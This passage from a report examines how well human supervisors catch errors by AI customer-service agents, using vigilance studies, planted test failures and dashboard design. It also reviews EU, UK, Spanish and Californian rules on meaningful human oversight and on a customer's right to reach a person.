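The best estimate is that she catches 30% of failures of this kind. With only 20 trials, her true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. If the company planted 80 failures and she caught 24, the range would narrow to between about 21% and 41%. Twenty trials are enough to rule out that she catches nearly everything, but too few to tell whether she is better than a colleague who caught eight.

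The score also doesn't show why she missed 14. At 50 seconds per chat, she can read at most 72 of the 234 chats an hour, or 31%. A perfectly attentive supervisor who opened greens at random would catch about six of the 20. A supervisor who glanced at all 20 and recognised only six would have the same score. The first has too many chats and the second needs training or a rest, so the company has to check which chats its supervisor opened before deciding what to do.

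The supervisor might also notice a failure too late, so the company should count a planted refund as caught only if she acted before the money would have gone out.

Estimating the number of real failures among the greens also requires a count of the real ones she caught. If she caught three in the same weeks, and real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones, the total would be about 3 ÷ 0.3, or ten. Using the full range for her catch rate, 12% to 54%, puts the total between six and 25. The estimate is less certain still because the number of real failures she caught depends partly on chance.

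The planted chats may well be easier to spot than the real ones. A company in a hurry will probably reuse chats that ended in complaints, in which the customer is visibly upset. Polite chats with a wrong answer are harder to collect because they never led to a complaint. A supervisor could therefore catch every planted chat and still miss all the real chats in which a polite customer got a wrong answer.

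Planting too many failures at once would also improve her performance during the test. With the detector set as before, she has about 19 failing greens in an eight-hour shift. Planting 20 more in the same shift would double that number, and she might notice that failures had become more common and look harder. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 cases over nine months to avoid this.

### What helps

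Mackworth's watchers performed best in the first half-hour, which suggests that supervisors should watch green conversations for about that long before switching to another task. The drawback of changing supervisors is that the new one doesn't know any of the conversations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and sharing long tasks among several people, but don't test these proposals in their paper.

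Breaks may also help with rare failures. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Caruso and colleagues found a shift in judgement, and both explanations could be true.

Mixing monitoring with customer work would give supervisors some variety and preserve their skills. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI for the second reason. But a supervisor who is answering her own customers isn't watching the green conversations, so alternating the two jobs is better for monitoring than doing both at once. No experiment has compared the two arrangements.

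Planted failures can improve attention as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes. In a control block, the T appeared in 10% of displays. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the 250 ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. Students then found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common and helped mainly with real targets that resembled them.

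A contact centre would struggle to copy this. In the scattered version, a quarter of all displays contained a T, and no company could plant failures in anything close to a quarter of its green conversations. The centre would also need to plant many kinds of failure, since practice with angry customers may not help a supervisor notice a wrong amount. Results from breast screening are also discouraging, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people check each image.

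Some obvious remedies have done poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and others to improve the search for rare targets. Making people answer more slowly didn't help, so a dashboard that disables the "approve" button for ten seconds would probably achieve little. Searching in pairs didn't help either, although Becker and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher did. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

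*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports two more approaches that worked. False feedback means telling people they missed something when they hadn't, which an employer could hardly do to its staff for long.

When a flag comes with a reason, the supervisor can check it faster and spends less time on each false alarm. In the Kyoto experiments, prompts with a reason got operators to step in, but the researchers didn't compare them with prompts without one. Mitchell and colleagues caution that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust the machine too much. The safest reason is one the supervisor can verify immediately from the customer's own words.

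For large refunds, the software could also prompt the supervisor to enter the amount she thinks is due before it shows her the AI agent's figure. Mitchell and colleagues propose this kind of step to keep people from anchoring on the machine's answer. She would have to read the chat to arrive at $60, and the software could then show her that the agent had proposed $120. The step would take her half a minute or more each time, so it makes sense only where a mistake is expensive.

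The strict setting of the earlier detector produces fewer flags and removes most of the false alarms, but it leaves seven more failures among the greens, where a supervisor will find few of them. Only better evidence, such as a comparison of the refund with the customer's words, could reduce both false alarms and missed failures.

Approval requests offer more room for improvement. Suppose 1% of all refund requests are wrong, but the rate is 20% when the amount doesn't match the customer's description. If the software sends the supervisor only the mismatches and pays the small, routine refunds itself, she sees far fewer requests and has good reason to look for a mistake in each one. The company would still have to check a random sample of the refunds she no longer sees.

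## What the law requires of a human supervisor

None of the main rules on AI customer service in the EU, the UK or the United States limits how many conversations one person may supervise. They cover whether customers know they are talking to software, whether they can reach a person, and who makes decisions that seriously affect them. A company usually needs no live supervisor for a chat about a late parcel. It may still have to compensate customers whom its AI agent misinforms, as Air Canada did in the Moffatt case.

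### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for uses it classes as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The system's provider must also enable the supervisor to "remain aware" of automation bias.

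Whether a chat is high-risk depends on what the AI agent is used for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and a few of them could come up in a contact centre. They include assessing a person's creditworthiness, as an agent would when deciding whether to lend, setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Explaining a credit-card statement is not on the list.

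The case is difficult when an AI agent only passes on a refusal from a separate scoring model, because the scoring model is high-risk but the agent may not be. A bank could assign the model's oversight to a credit officer who never sees the chats.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

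Article 50 separately requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms is unchanged. One sentence at the start of a chat is enough to meet this duty, and no one has to monitor the conversation for it.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a ratio of supervisors to conversations. It requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. One person supervising thirty loan chats might satisfy Article 14 or breach it, depending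 on whether she could detect and correct the errors in practice.

There is no settled way to check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A traffic-light dashboard with a "take over" button would do well on a checklist but might do badly in an experiment with planted failures.

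The rule on automation bias also gives limited protection, because a supervisor can know about the bias and still approve a wrong refund. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers, who supply the systems, and deployers, who use them. In a contact centre, the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many chats the supervisor has at once.

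### Decisions that seriously affect a customer

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A company may use such decisions only in certain cases, for example when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires it. Even then, the person can normally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

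A company can avoid these restrictions if a person genuinely takes part in the decision. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, summarised its own and its European counterparts' guidance as requiring that the reviewer's involvement be more than a token gesture and that she have the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) also reports the regulator's warning that if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated in law. An approval rate of 97% wouldn't prove that reviewers had failed to assess the output, but a company with no other evidence that they had done so would be in a weak position.

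*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London public-sector technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and a live supervisor matters mainly for this role. The law can also require a company to provide human review, which a colleague can do by reconsidering a refusal the next day.

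The UK has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). British companies can now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. When they do, they must tell the customer about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. They can therefore either review every such decision properly or automate it openly with these safeguards.

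Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer must understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant information, and have the authority to change the outcome. She must review every decision before the company applies it. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The company should also record how she took part.

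In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026. The Act also lets ministers define by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, so the UK could set a ratio without passing another Act.

The ICO considers a traffic-light system for recruitment in a case study in *Meaningful human involvement*. Software scores job applicants red, amber or green, and a hiring manager makes the final selection. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has access to every applicant's answers and makes the final decision.

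The same reasoning should apply in a contact centre, although there supervisors neglect the green chats. If the AI agent makes a significant decision in a green chat that the supervisor could have opened but didn't, she wasn't meaningfully involved in that decision.

### Laws on reaching a person

Other new laws give customers a right to speak to a person, and Spain's is unusually detailed. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), published in the official gazette (BOE), bans companies from using bots as the only form of customer service. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves at the start. Companies also can't cut a customer off because the wait has become too long.

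The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, as well as large companies in other sectors. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to KPMG (2026).

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This could mean either that 95% of customers must each get an answer in under three minutes, or that the average wait among that 95% must be under three minutes.

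The supervisor with 30 chats who is busy with takeovers 70% of the time would fail on either reading. If customers who ask for a person join the same queue as everyone else, about 56% of them would wait longer than three minutes. To meet the stricter reading, she could spend no more than about a tenth of her time on takeovers, so only about 0.6% of her chats could need her. Ten supervisors sharing 300 chats would meet it even if each were busy 70% of the time, with only 2.5% of customers waiting longer than three minutes. Unless the company has other workers to take requests for a person, Spain's law therefore limits how many chats one supervisor can cover, even though it doesn't specify a ratio.

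A customer unhappy with the worker who answers can ask for that worker's supervisor or a quality department. If the company can't transfer her within three minutes, it may contact her later the same working day. A supervisor who also watches AI chats would have to make time for these complaints.

Financial companies first follow the rules for their sector. The law amends those rules to require a human operator, but the amended rules require only an answer as soon as possible within the company's resources. It is therefore unclear whether the three-minute target binds banks.

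California's rule is more lenient. From 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The lone supervisor at 70% load would have to call back about 24% of the customers in her queue. The rule probably comes from Assembly Bill 1609. In July, MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) reported that the bill would apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

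Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, writes that states are passing laws of this kind and criticises Washington for leaving some customers stuck with chatbots. One federal bill, summarised in the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), would require companies to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are using AI, transfer the customer immediately to a person in the United States on request, and certify each year that they comply. The bill dates from July 2025 and was still in a Senate committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview*.

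Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* reports that the Federal Communications Commission voted to seek comments on a narrower rule, which would let customers of communications providers ask for a worker based in the United States. The proposal is mostly about where workers are, not about AI. It could reduce the number of people answering calls. Sanas's chief executive argued that the extra cost would push companies towards automation, though his firm has an interest in the outcome.

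### Two chats on one screen

In an invented example, a retailer sells in Spain and Britain and offers its own credit card. One supervisor has thirty of its AI chats open. The signal stays green both for a customer in Madrid who asks about a late parcel and for a customer in Leeds who asks to raise his credit limit from £1,000 to £2,000.

The AI agent introduces itself as software and tells the customer that her parcel will arrive on Thursday. She asks for a person at 10:04:10, and the supervisor joins at 10:06:30. Spain's law requires the retailer to prove that it has complied. The conversation's traffic-light colour doesn't help with this, but the transcript proves that the retailer told her about the AI, and the log proves that she waited two minutes and 20 seconds.

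The log can't show how many requests for a human the software failed to recognise. A customer might write "is anyone actually there?" and leave when the AI agent replies with a tracking number. If the software doesn't count that as a request, the log will make the retailer's service look better than it is. Spain requires most companies to have an outside auditor check their measurements, which must be within 5% of the true value. To find missed requests, the auditor would need to read a sample of chats in which the log shows none.

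Nobody can confirm from the log that Thursday was the correct delivery date, either. No rule on human oversight requires anyone to check such a date, so the retailer may leave this chat entirely to the AI agent.

Suppose a scoring model rejects a customer's credit limit increase, the AI agent politely passes on the refusal, the customer thanks it, and the supervisor never opens the chat. The ICO's draft guidance has a very similar example, in which a bank's system decides by itself whether to offer customers a higher limit. That example has no meaningful human involvement because nobody reviews a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The guidance also treats the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision, so refusing this increase probably counts as one too.

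The refusal may have followed from a decision by the retailer's managers that no customer gets an increase in the first six months. The ICO says that when software simply applies a rule like this, a human has already made the decision. In that case, the restrictions on automated decisions wouldn't apply.

If the model did make the decision, the log is evidence against any claim that the supervisor oversaw it, since it shows that she never opened the chat. But the retailer hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can treat the refusal as an automated decision, provided it told the customer so and gave him a way to contest it and have a person reconsider it. To prove that, it needs a record of what it told him and what happened to any challenge, which a history of signal colours doesn't provide.

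A red flag after the refusal would come too late to make the decision a human one, because the customer already has his answer. If he objects, having the supervisor reconsider the refusal could still serve as one of the safeguards, but only if she has the authority to raise his limit.

If the retailer wants to say that a person made the decision, the AI agent has to wait for the supervisor's approval before it refuses. A log entry showing that she clicked "approve" after five seconds doesn't prove that she reviewed the case. Stronger evidence would show that she opened the customer's credit file, record what she considered, and establish that she could have granted the increase. Her results on wrong refusals deliberately added to test her would help show that her reviews can change the outcome.

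For a customer in the EU, the score itself may count as the decision. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 of the GDPR would therefore still apply if a supervisor simply followed the score. From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will also apply to the scoring model.

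Proper review takes time but is possible. If one chat in fifty led to a proposed refusal, the supervisor would have between four and five to review each hour. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 23 minutes of that hour. None of these rules requires the retailer to decide during the chat, so it could instead send these cases to a credit specialist and tell customers that they will have an answer by the next day.
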